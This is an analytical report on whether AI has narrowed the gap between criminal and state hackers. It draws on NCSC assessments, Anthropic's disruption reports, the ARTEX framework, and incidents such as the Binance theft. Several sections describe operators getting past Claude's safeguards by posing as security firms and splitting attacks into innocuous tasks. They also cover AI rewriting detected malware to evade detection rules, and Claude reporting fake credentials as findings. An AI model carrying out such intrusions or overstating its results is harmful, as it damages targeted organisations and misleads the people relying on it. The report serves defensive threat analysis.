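| The most significant development is AI-assisted research into flaws and exploits | To 2027 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
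| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure | By 2028 | Likely | 55–75% |
| A ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure involves AI-powered malware | By 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI increases attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Not stated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI fundamentally changes attackers' goals | Not stated | Unlikely | 25–35% |
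| China intends to use AI against UK critical infrastructure | Present | Highly likely | 80–90% |

Most of these judgements concern attackers in general, but Horne's remarks about China bear more directly on the states' lead. In a speech prepared for 3 November, he called China "best positioned" to use AI against the UK's infrastructure and described its activity as the "most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge the UK faces". The forecast about ransomware complicates this view, because ransomware is mainly a criminal business and the NCSC evidently thinks that non-state groups can threaten vital services too.

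The NCSC is well placed to compare criminals with states. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessment of the threat to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public material, whereas an AI company sees the attackers who use its own models. But outsiders cannot check the classified intelligence.

In a 2026 lecture at RUSI, Horne attributed three-quarters of the past year's attacks on UK critical infrastructure to hostile states. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting this infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026, including attacks by criminals. In Mandiant's 2024 caseload, criminal intrusions far outnumbered state-backed ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that governments value a foothold in a rival's power grid, while criminals go where they expect a payment. Horne's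 figure is therefore better evidence of who wants to attack infrastructure than of who could. It also depends on attribution, and if investigators inferred a state's involvement partly from an attacker's skill, they relied on a sign that Anthropic now considers unreliable.

### How far weak defences explain criminals' success

Horne blamed the expected rise in incidents on British organisations that had spent decades "doing tech on the cheap". He said attackers could now find and exploit the resulting weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Similarly, according to the November blog post, good security practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen.

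The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has reached much the same conclusion from its own cases. By November 2026 it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving attack frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), CISA found that attackers using the frameworks rely on the same tactics and vulnerabilities as before, but work faster and target more organisations at once. CISA does not give a count or separate attempts from successful break-ins.

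On this argument, how much an attacker gains from AI depends on the defender. Suppose a company runs fifty servers and has forgotten to update one. A person working by hand might give up before reaching it, while a framework will probably try all fifty. If the company has updated every server, trying them all gains the attacker very little. The breaches of 2026 would then mostly reflect poor maintenance, and a developer with good defences would have no strong reason to move criminals from OC3 to OC4.

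That is a fair objection to treating every large breach as proof of state-level skill, but it expects a lot of defenders. Any company with thousands of employees and machines will sometimes have a forgotten key or an unprotected interface. The NCSC warns that AI can find these in minutes, when they might once have gone unnoticed for years. Companies used to have some protection because intruders ran out of time, and they may not have known how much they relied on this.

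An attacker who uses old flaws may also be capable of more advanced attacks. States use old flaws too, because a sensible agency does not use up a zero-day on a system it can enter through a known flaw. When defences are weak, it is therefore hard to infer the upper limit of either a criminal group's or a state's capability from its successful attacks.

### States gain from AI as well

Anthropic's argument about labour implies that small groups gain more from AI than well-staffed agencies do. But two espionage campaigns the company disrupted show that agencies can also gain a great deal.

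Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators chose the targets, and Claude then explored the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

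Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People intervened at a few points, mainly to approve the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it.

The operators got this help by deceiving Claude. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. They relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and the software they wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

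Because the tools were free, other attackers could copy the method, as Anthropic predicted at the time and confirmed in 2026. The organisation behind it was harder to copy. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to additional teams for sustained operations once the first intrusions had met their aims. A lone operator may be able to match those intrusions but has no second team to exploit the access.

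Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the other campaign. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), the activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The hackers targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. They broke into companies that provide hotel Wi-Fi and redirected travellers to servers they controlled. They repeatedly pursued Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, as well as companies in the drone supply chain.

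They stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system from a company that makes military drones. They then used Claude to work out the system's design, components and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. This is skilled engineering work, and its results are worth much more to a government at war than to a gang.

The group also used AI to check whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product detected it, the group used Claude to identify the detected parts, modify them and put them back into use. A new detection rule normally slows an attacker down. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, get around such rules faster than defenders can write and install them.

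Public cases like these probably understate how much states use AI. Anthropic can observe only people who use Claude, and an agency with secrets to protect has good reason to run models on its own computers.

Even so, the two campaigns do not show that the gap between states and small groups has stayed the same. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes an agency's team of 100 twice as productive and a lone activist ten times as productive. The agency gains the equivalent of 100 people and the activist only nine, so the absolute gap widens. But the agency used to do 100 times as much as the activist and now does 20 times as much, so the relative gap narrows.

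Neither comparison helps a company much in choosing its defences. A company with SL3 defences needs to know whether a gang can now get through them. States may well have kept their lead by advancing at the same time, but that lead would not stop a gang from breaching SL3.

### ARTEX and the attack on the European Commission

The short history of ARTEX, the penetration-testing framework that Google warned about in October, can support both views. ARTEX came out in July 2026 as open-source software and uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws. Attackers adopted it within weeks. Its code disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to spread. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and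 professional testers.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November and a broader warning about this class of tools on 5 December. It reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors worldwide, and that some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The December warning describes tools that automate the steps of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft, with people still directing them. It names no victims and doesn't give the number of incidents.

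The best-documented ARTEX campaigns come from groups linked to China. Microsoft reported that one of them, Storm-0940, used it in a supply-chain attack through the software company ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. CrowdStrike, a security firm, tied another group, Vapor Panda, to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers planted malware at nine of them.

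The most prominent victim is the European Commission, which detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October. It reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission confirmed the attack only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), the EU had never before reported a cyberattack involving an AI tool.

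Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier referred to an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not identify the tool. The link to ARTEX rests on Politico's report that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, had identified the tool. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) reports that the Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption does not directly measure what the attackers achieved. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) adds that the full extent of the damage remained unclear.

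People who think AI has closed the gap can point out that free software apparently helped somebody disrupt the European Commission for more than a week. Shaun Williams of the security firm SentinelOne made a similar point about ARTEX, telling Martin that such tools let attackers find and exploit flaws faster, more cheaply and "with less skill than ever before". A sceptic can answer that nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and that if it was a state, the incident is no evidence of what criminals can do. The absence of a known ransom demand makes an ordinary extortion gang somewhat less likely, but it is also consistent with an activist, or a gang that the Commission stopped early.

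The Chinese campaigns fit neither view well. State-linked groups used the same free tool as criminals, so the software gave them no advantage in that kind of operation. But this is to be expected under RAND's scale, which distinguishes a state's standard operations from its top-priority ones. A group that wants to try 2,250 accounts quickly has no reason to risk its best methods, and ARTEX does not reveal what those methods are.

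### What AI does not supply

The strongest argument for the states' lead is that a language model cannot provide spies, legal cover, intercepted communications or long-held secret access, though it can help someone plan to use them. This argument holds however good current frameworks are.

Access that an agency has kept secret for years is perhaps the hardest state advantage to reproduce. An agency that broke into a supplier's network a decade ago and has stayed hidden since can use that access when it needs to. A gang that starts today cannot make up those ten years by working quickly, and current frameworks are noisy, which makes it harder to begin.

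Recruiting human agents is a different problem for a small group. A chatbot can write a persuasive message to a discontented engineer, but an intelligence service can follow up with years of payments, protection from arrest, or threats to relatives who live under its government. Tampering with hardware and intercepting traffic also depend on physical access or a government's authority.

But some of these barriers are lower than they look. The Russia-linked hackers redirected hotel guests' connections by breaking into private Wi-Fi providers, not by giving orders to a national network, and a capable criminal group could attempt the same. Criminals can also bribe employees. They would find it much harder to replace long-established access and immunity from prosecution, because neither depends on a clever technical method.

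This argument also applies only to attacks that need these resources. Of the 38 routes to model weights in RAND's study, 26 involve neither physical access nor recruiting or pressuring people. If one of those routes is open, the criminals' lack of spies will not protect the developer.

### How long the present limits might last

The NCSC warns in its November post that today's noisy frameworks may become harder to detect if their makers "prioritise stealth". The frameworks began as tools for companies testing their own systems, and testers often have little need to hide, so the noise may come from the software's original purpose rather than a limit of AI. Many of the frameworks are open source, so attackers can change them. The Russia-linked group's routine for altering detected malware already shows one way AI can help an intruder avoid notice.

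Reliance on known flaws may not last either. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest cyber range AISI has built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the range had no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

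A cyber range is a simulation, so success there does not show that a criminal could do the same to a company with alert defenders. But AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model of similar ability by around the middle of 2027.

The position can change quickly. In its assessment of the period to 2025, the NCSC thought it highly likely that the more sophisticated uses of AI would remain restricted to well-resourced attackers. By November 2026, it was attributing a rise in attacks to frameworks and cheap models that almost anyone could obtain. The forecast may still have been right for the period it covered, but the restriction did not last long afterwards.

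Defenders will also use AI, which might restore some of the old balance. But David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who co-wrote the November post, thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

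## The view that states and criminals cannot be separated

Anthropic and the NCSC disagree about how far criminals have caught up with states, but both compare the two as separate groups. Some analysts doubt that attackers can usefully be sorted this way, because people, tools and stolen goods pass between governments and criminals so often. If they are right, a company cannot rely on a threat model that assumes only states can carry out the hardest attacks, even if no gang has ever built a state's capability for itself. A gang could buy some of that capability, or get it from a government that finds the gang useful.

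*2026 State of Security* (2026), a report by Recorded Future, a company that tracks cyber threats, makes this case most broadly. Levi Gundert, the company's chief security and intelligence officer, writes in the foreword that state objectives, criminal capability and private-sector technology "increasingly reinforce one another". Gundert thinks this gives victims less warning and makes it easier for governments to deny involvement.

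*The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025), a commentary from the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, also describes a "blurring of lines between state and criminal actors". Its example is a 2025 attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. A criminal collective claimed the attack, according to Recorded Future, but investigators were also examining possible Russian links. Chatham House treated those links as unconfirmed, so the attack is better evidence that state involvement can remain uncertain for a long time than that a state was involved.

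The argument does not depend on AI, because governments and criminals were sharing people and tools well before the campaigns that Anthropic reported in September. Recorded Future judged in February 2026 that AI-powered malware was still largely experimental, but those campaigns make that judgement look out of date.

### The Changsha group

Some people do work that would suit a government without clearly working for one. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one such group. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, and two members are undergraduates in the school of computer and communication engineering at a university in the province. One of the students had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic does not accuse either company of taking part.

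The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries and companies in energy, healthcare, finance and manufacturing. It stole hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also reached a retailer's production systems and showed that it could change them while they were running.

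Network intrusions ran in parallel with surveys of foreign governments' systems, malware development, a search for flaws in security products, and intelligence gathering. The research and intelligence gathering continued when the operators were away.

The group found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month, using a workflow aimed at network appliances (the devices that connect and protect an organisation's network). AI agents examined the appliances' software, suggested where it might be flawed and tested exploits on copies in a lab. Anthropic calls the zero-days only "possible", so some may have been false alarms. But the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and had working exploits for several families of appliances. It tried to exploit the same kinds of appliance at government organisations around the world, though Anthropic doesn't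 say how often it succeeded. The group, which included two students, was building a stock of zero-days, which RAND considers one of the advantages of established states.

Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of the evidence points to a government customer. Thirteen AI agents collected public material on a schedule from sources such as US military and government websites. Anthropic says the collection matched state intelligence priorities. Another program summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report, then sent it to a distribution portal, which suggests the group expected somebody to read it.

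Yet Anthropic does not identify any agency that gave the group orders or money. It also reports that the AI workflows targeted organisations worldwide, but the operators concentrated their hands-on work "exclusively on domestic China victims". The Southeast Asian records presumably came from the automated workflows. Focusing on Chinese victims would be an odd choice for a team working only for a foreign-intelligence service. Anthropic's evidence fits several explanations. The members may have been contractors who robbed local companies on the side, or students building a portfolio to show employers or buyers. A domestic security agency might also have wanted the Chinese data.

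An organisation that owns one of the vulnerable appliances needs to fix it whichever explanation is right. But what the group did next would depend on which one is right. A contractor would probably hand a good exploit to a client, while a student with no client might sell it to whoever paid most.

### Exploits and spyware built for governments

Tools move more easily than people, because a buyer can use software without hiring whoever wrote it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three sets of users in 2025. In February, Google captured parts of the kit when a surveillance company's customer was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against selected visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a financially motivated group operating from China had put the whole kit on many fake websites, mostly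 about finance, to steal cryptocurrency.

Google does not know how the kit passed from one group to the next, but thinks the kit's spread points to an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. The kit worked only on iPhone software versions released up to December 2023, so by the time the criminals used it, their victims had gone nearly two years without a full update. Google warns that several groups have now acquired advanced techniques that they can reuse with newly discovered flaws, so the techniques may prove more valuable than the kit itself.

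Coruna may have begun as an American tool. Two former employees of L3Harris, a US defence contractor, told TechCrunch that the company's Trenchant division had developed it at least in part, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Trenchant makes surveillance tools for agencies of the Five Eyes countries. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets and selling them to a Russian broker. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) mentions speculation that the United States lost control of Coruna through such a sale, but this remains unproven.

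Williams's own case is much clearer. CyberScoop reports that he took at least eight exploits or parts of exploits, which prosecutors said were restricted to use by the US government and its allies. He sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and was sentenced to 87 months in prison, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. According to Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, the broker, Operation Zero, says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

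Williams committed this crime for money, and it probably helped a state. He had also worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, but his government service did not stop him from selling. Other thieves could offer stolen access, data and perhaps model weights to a government through a similar broker.

Private spyware companies often have more capability than the governments they supply. As many as 80 governments have reportedly bought commercial spyware, which Recorded Future argues lets states with less mature hacking programmes carry out sophisticated surveillance. Sanctions have not ended this trade. After the United States sanctioned the Intellexa consortium, activity linked to its Predator spyware fell, but it had picked up again by mid-2025, with a new government client in Mozambique.

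Spyware companies are therefore non-state groups with close to state-level capability in one narrow field, and they had it before AI could do much of the work. Chatham House adds that suppliers increasingly sell intrusion tools on the open market. But most documented customers for the best spyware are governments, so the trade is stronger evidence that states can buy capability than that gangs can.

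### Criminals whom governments tolerate or hire

A government can help a gang a great deal by leaving it alone. Recorded Future describes Russia's relationship with cybercriminals as long documented and "even written into ransomware code", some of which avoids computers that use Russian. A gang that attacks only foreigners has less reason to fear the local police. Legal protection is one of the advantages of state backing that AI cannot supply, but a tolerant government can give it to a gang with almost no effort.

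Some governments seem to go further and give criminals work. Recorded Future says it has identified ransomware groups "receiving direct tasking from Russian state security services". It names neither the groups nor the tasks, so outsiders cannot judge how much control the services had. It suggests that Russia's motive is the benefit it gets when criminals disrupt critical infrastructure in NATO countries. If the Russian state openly attacked a hospital, NATO might treat that as an act of war and invoke Article 5, its mutual-defence clause.

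Iran-based groups have used ransomware to make destructive attacks on Israeli targets look like extortion. The FBI has also accused state-aligned hackers of working with the ransomware groups NoEscape, RansomHouse and ALPHV. Recorded Future points out that such arrangements can make money for both the hackers and the government while serving the government's aims.

States can also disguise their operations as activism. NoName057(16) presents itself as an independent pro-Russian group and is known for flooding websites with traffic. A US indictment attributes its activity to people tied to a Russian centre that monitors young people online and to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. If the indictment is right, a company that lists NoName057(16) under "activists" in its threat model has misclassified it. But Recorded Future also describes groups that support their country without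 coordinating with its government, and whose closest links are probably to other activists or to criminals. State involvement varies even among groups on the same side of a conflict.

### The Binance theft

Unusually, the North Korean state itself steals for money. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) cites the analysis firm TRM, which found that most of the money moved in about 20 minutes and that the theft was the largest of its kind on record.

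TRM said it had "high confidence" that the thief was TraderTraitor, which it describes as North Korea's elite hacking unit. Chainalysis, another analysis firm, also thought TraderTraitor was the likely culprit. Two days after the theft, the FBI said that North Korea was responsible, as Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Kim Yo Jong, speaking for the North Korean government, denied the accusation and called it an "absurd" attempt to damage the country's image.

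*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The company's security team caught it and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer and other developers. In September, they contacted a software engineer about a fake job, and during the second interview they persuaded the engineer to download an assignment containing malware. They had begun moving to other devices by 20 October and reached critical wallet tools by 29 October. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion, a little under half of the amount stolen.

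A rule that treats theft for profit as crime and spying as state activity would have misclassified the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Motive is a particularly poor basis for classifying North Korean hackers. Recorded Future counted eighteen North Korean cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 and found that the country's hackers increasingly combined theft with espionage. North Korea also places workers in foreign companies under false identities, where they can earn a salary, steal data and gather intelligence from the same job.

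The size of a theft is not a much better guide to whether a state was responsible. The FBI has blamed the same North Korean hackers for the theft of billions from Binance and for much smaller thefts, including $60 million from Alphapo and $37 million from CoinsPaid in 2023, according to The Record. The amount stolen depends heavily on how much money the victim holds and how quickly it reacts. Binance said that it lost time because it had to develop procedures for revoking access while the attack was under way.

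The hackers' persistence is more revealing. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. A state that pays its hackers whether or not they succeed can sustain that many failures. A gang might also keep trying, because a single success could be worth billions, but few have been this persistent against one company.

The Binance case also counts against the strongest version of the view. Several investigators agreed on a culprit within days, which would have been difficult if states and criminals could not be separated. TRM relied on features that matched earlier North Korean thefts, including one of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Investigators can therefore sometimes recognise a state by its habits even when its motive looks criminal. Attacks by a group with no such history would be harder to attribute, and wrong attributions can distort any comparison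 of published campaigns.

### Direction and protection by a state

Critics of the view can accept all these exchanges and still argue that it matters whether a government directs or protects an attacker, first for deterrence. A government can threaten or bargain with another government, while police can arrest criminals if no state shelters them. Recorded Future's explanation of Russia's conduct depends on this difference, since Moscow would gain little from using gangs if NATO treated their attacks the same as a state's.

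Protection can also end when a government changes its mind. Chinese-speaking criminals ran large scam compounds in Myanmar with little interference until public anger in China led Beijing to press for their closure. Myanmar then extradited some of the leaders, a few of whom face the death penalty. Many compounds are still running, but police in other countries could hardly have achieved this much by themselves.

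State direction also affects whom attackers target and how long they stay. RedMike, a Chinese state-sponsored group also known as Salt Typhoon, targeted more than 1,000 network devices linked to telecommunications companies in over 100 countries. Those were only about 8% of the exposed devices of that type, which suggests the group picked its targets carefully. It then quietly kept its access for intelligence purposes. By contrast, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected keys from any app that exposed them.

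The most capable states may also be saving their best tools. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026) quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling advanced zero-days: "we don’t really see what they have, only what they use".

Analysts who hold this view can reply that a government can also give criminals direction and protection. A gang that takes orders from a security service attacks the targets the service chooses, and a gang that its government tolerates can work for years without much fear of arrest. These analysts could argue that it is more useful to ask separately what an attacker can do, who protects it and who chooses its targets. For the Changsha group, Anthropic's report largely answers the question about capability but leaves the other two open. A company defending itself needs to know what the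 attacker can do first, and it rarely has time to wait for the other answers.

The reply is convincing about protection and the choice of targets, but less convincing about persistence and the best tools. No public case described here involves a government giving a gang long-held secret access, the power to intercept communications or a stock of unused zero-days. Coruna came closest, but it reached criminals only after Apple had fixed the flaws it exploited. A company would be unwise to assume that criminal attackers have limited capabilities, but the known exchanges do not give gangs the means to carry out a state's top-priority operations.

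## Do published campaigns show equal capability?

Published campaigns support parts of both Anthropic's position and the NCSC's on whether criminals now have the same capabilities as states. Criminals match states in speed, number of victims and ability to trick employees, but trail them in using zero-days and staying hidden. Public evidence does not show whether criminals could break into the hardest targets, or tamper with hardware, as well as states can.

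Most of the best figures describe 2025, before AI-run intrusions became common. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches directly resulted from AI. The vast majority of breaches still came from human and organisational failures. The 2025 figures are therefore mainly a baseline for judging what AI has changed since.

### What criminals could do before AI agents

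According to the FBI and CISA (2023), the ransomware gang Clop began exploiting a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files, on 27 May 2023. Cybersecurity Dive reports that about 100 initial compromises led to breaches at nearly 2,300 organisations, some of them three or four steps removed from the software. The total later passed 2,700 organisations and 93 million people. The FBI and CISA also report that Clop had already used zero-days against two other file-transfer products, in 2020–21 and in early 2023. A criminal gang had used zero-days repeatedly and reached thousands of victims well before the campaigns of 2026, so neither achievement proves that AI has closed a capability gap.

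Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, broke into well-defended companies without any novel zero-days. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) covers the group's attacks on dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. Lapsus$ and similar groups deceived employees, bought stolen login details and took over phone numbers to intercept sign-in codes. The Board asked how companies breached by such a group could expect to withstand organised crime syndicates or states.

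But Lapsus$ failed against some targets. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that organisations with several mature layers of defence resisted best, especially if they used stronger sign-in methods or quickly noticed suspicious account activity. Lapsus$ moved on quickly and rarely followed up its demands for money. Its record shows that a famous, well-funded company can be an easier target than it looks, but gives little evidence of whether amateurs can match a state's patience.

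### Zero-days

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counts 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Google attributed 42 of the 90 to specific types of attacker, and SecurityWeek and Computer Weekly give the breakdown.

| Type of attacker | Zero-days in 2025 | Of which only "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware companies and their customers | 18 | 3 |
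| State espionage groups | 15 | 3 |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | Not given separately |

Clement Lecigne, a Google security engineer, told The Record that most of the spyware companies Google tracks "primarily sell to nation-states". If all the spyware cases count as state activity, states used 33 of the 42 and criminals used nine. If the spyware cases are left out, the gap is fairly small, with fifteen for states and nine for criminals.

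Criminals' use of zero-days has not risen steadily either. Charrier and colleagues attributed ten zero-days to financially motivated groups in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025. Chinese espionage groups alone used about as many as all known criminal groups combined, with 12, five and at least ten in the same years.

The two kinds of attacker also tend to use zero-days differently. Just over half of those that Google attributed to state espionage groups affected security products and devices at the edge of a network, where intruders can stay for a long time because defenders see little. Clop's associates used theirs for another mass theft, from customers of Oracle's business software. Some flaws are hard to assign to either kind of attacker. When one criminal group first used a zero-day to break in, hackers possibly linked to a Russian group that does both crime and espionage were using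 the same flaw.

AI may change these numbers, but no full count for 2026 exists yet. The criminal zero-day that Google believes AI helped to develop bypassed the second step of a login, so it worked only for someone who already had a valid password. It was therefore much less powerful than an exploit that takes over a browser. It relied on a mistake in the program's logic, a kind of flaw that Google says AI models are good at finding and older automated tools often miss. The North Korean group APT45 used thousands of AI prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. On the evidence so far, criminals trail states in zero-days, though some can clearly obtain them.

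### Speed and number of victims

Criminals are at least as fast as states. In its annual threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) put their average "breakout time", the time between entering a network and moving to another system within it, at 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. In a later threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes in the first half of 2026.

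The same report describes Chinese state-linked groups attacking within 24 hours of a flaw's disclosure. That measures how quickly they prepared an attack, so it is not directly comparable with the five-minute figure. But there is no sign that criminals are slower than state groups once they are inside a network.

AI is only one possible reason for this speed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the median handover of access from the group that broke in to a second group took 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in instead of selling the access later. Better cooperation between criminals can explain that change without AI. Spies who want to stay in a network for a year also have less reason to hurry.

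Criminals match or exceed states in the number of victims too. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took data from thousands of customers of a software supplier, while the Chinese group Vapor Panda planted malware at nine organisations in its ARTEX campaign. These totals reflect the attackers' goals as much as their abilities, because a gang can try to sell or ransom almost anyone's data, while an intelligence agency may run a whole operation to read one ministry's email.

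### Staying hidden and making tools

States have their clearest lead in how long they remain undetected. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. The average was 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that Google links to Chinese espionage. Many organisations keep activity records for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they can no longer work out how the intruder got in.

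Mandiant does not give a separate median for criminals, and a short stay would not prove that they couldn't stay longer. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers, who had to announce it to get paid. The Oracle thefts suggest that criminals can wait. Charrier and colleagues say the exploitation began by 9 August 2025, but the extortion emails began only in late September. That is around seven weeks of activity across many victims, though it does not show that the thieves stayed inside any one network throughout. Criminals therefore trail states on the public record, but part of the difference comes from their business model.

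Writing custom tools no longer separates state hackers from non-state ones. SecurityWeek reports that TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the six-hour credential theft, has developed its own malware and released some of it publicly. The Russia-linked hackers in Anthropic's September report had a broader set of tools, including two families of Windows malware, tools for attacking phones, a phishing platform and a console for managing stolen accounts. But the Chinese state campaign of 2025 relied mostly on free software.

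States have the advantage in tools that survive discovery. BRICKSTORM runs on network devices that cannot run ordinary security software, and Kutscher says it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up efforts. Criminals match states at writing useful attack software, but there is little public evidence that they can build and maintain something as durable.

### Hard targets, people and hardware

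States choose hard targets more often than criminals do. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that Horne named Russia, China and Iran among the states targeting Britain's essential services. But this is again evidence of what states want, and it doesn't show whether criminals could attack the same targets.

Success rates do not settle the question either. The lone French-speaking activist broke into at least a third of the known targets, a higher share than the Chinese state campaign of 2025, but the activist's targets were probably easier to enter. No public dataset shows how the two fared against similar defences, so it remains unknown whether criminals match states against hard targets.

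Criminals match states at deceiving employees. Voice phishing, in which a caller persuades someone to give access, accounted for 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 and was the second most common way in. Email phishing fell to 6%. CrowdStrike reports that intrusions through voice phishing doubled in the first half of 2026. Placing people inside a company for months is a different skill, and North Korea's programme is the best documented. Its workers used false identities and went undetected for a median of 122 days.

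Hardware is the hardest area to judge, because tampering by state or non-state attackers rarely becomes public. The Cyber Safety Review Board urged phone companies to detect and remotely wipe tablets stolen from their shops, since criminals could use them to take over customers' numbers. But stealing a tablet takes far less capability than secretly altering a server before it reaches a data centre.

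### What 832 banned accounts show

None of these comparisons isolates what AI contributed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, chose only banned accounts with enough detail to match the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

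Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, calculated by adding three components: the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Someone who built working malware but had no known victim could still score highly, because a zero for one component did not cancel the others. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

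The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more users asking for help operating inside networks they had already entered. These users were still a minority. Over the whole year, 560 of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between a victim's systems.

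The researchers also question whether using a wide range of techniques still shows that an attacker is skilled. Investigators could once treat it as a sign of skill because learning many techniques took a person years or required a team of specialists. An AI model can supply techniques that its user never learned. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a well-resourced, mature operation five years earlier.

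The number of techniques an account used was weakly correlated with its risk score (r = 0.27) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The Chinese state campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude link the techniques into one operation.

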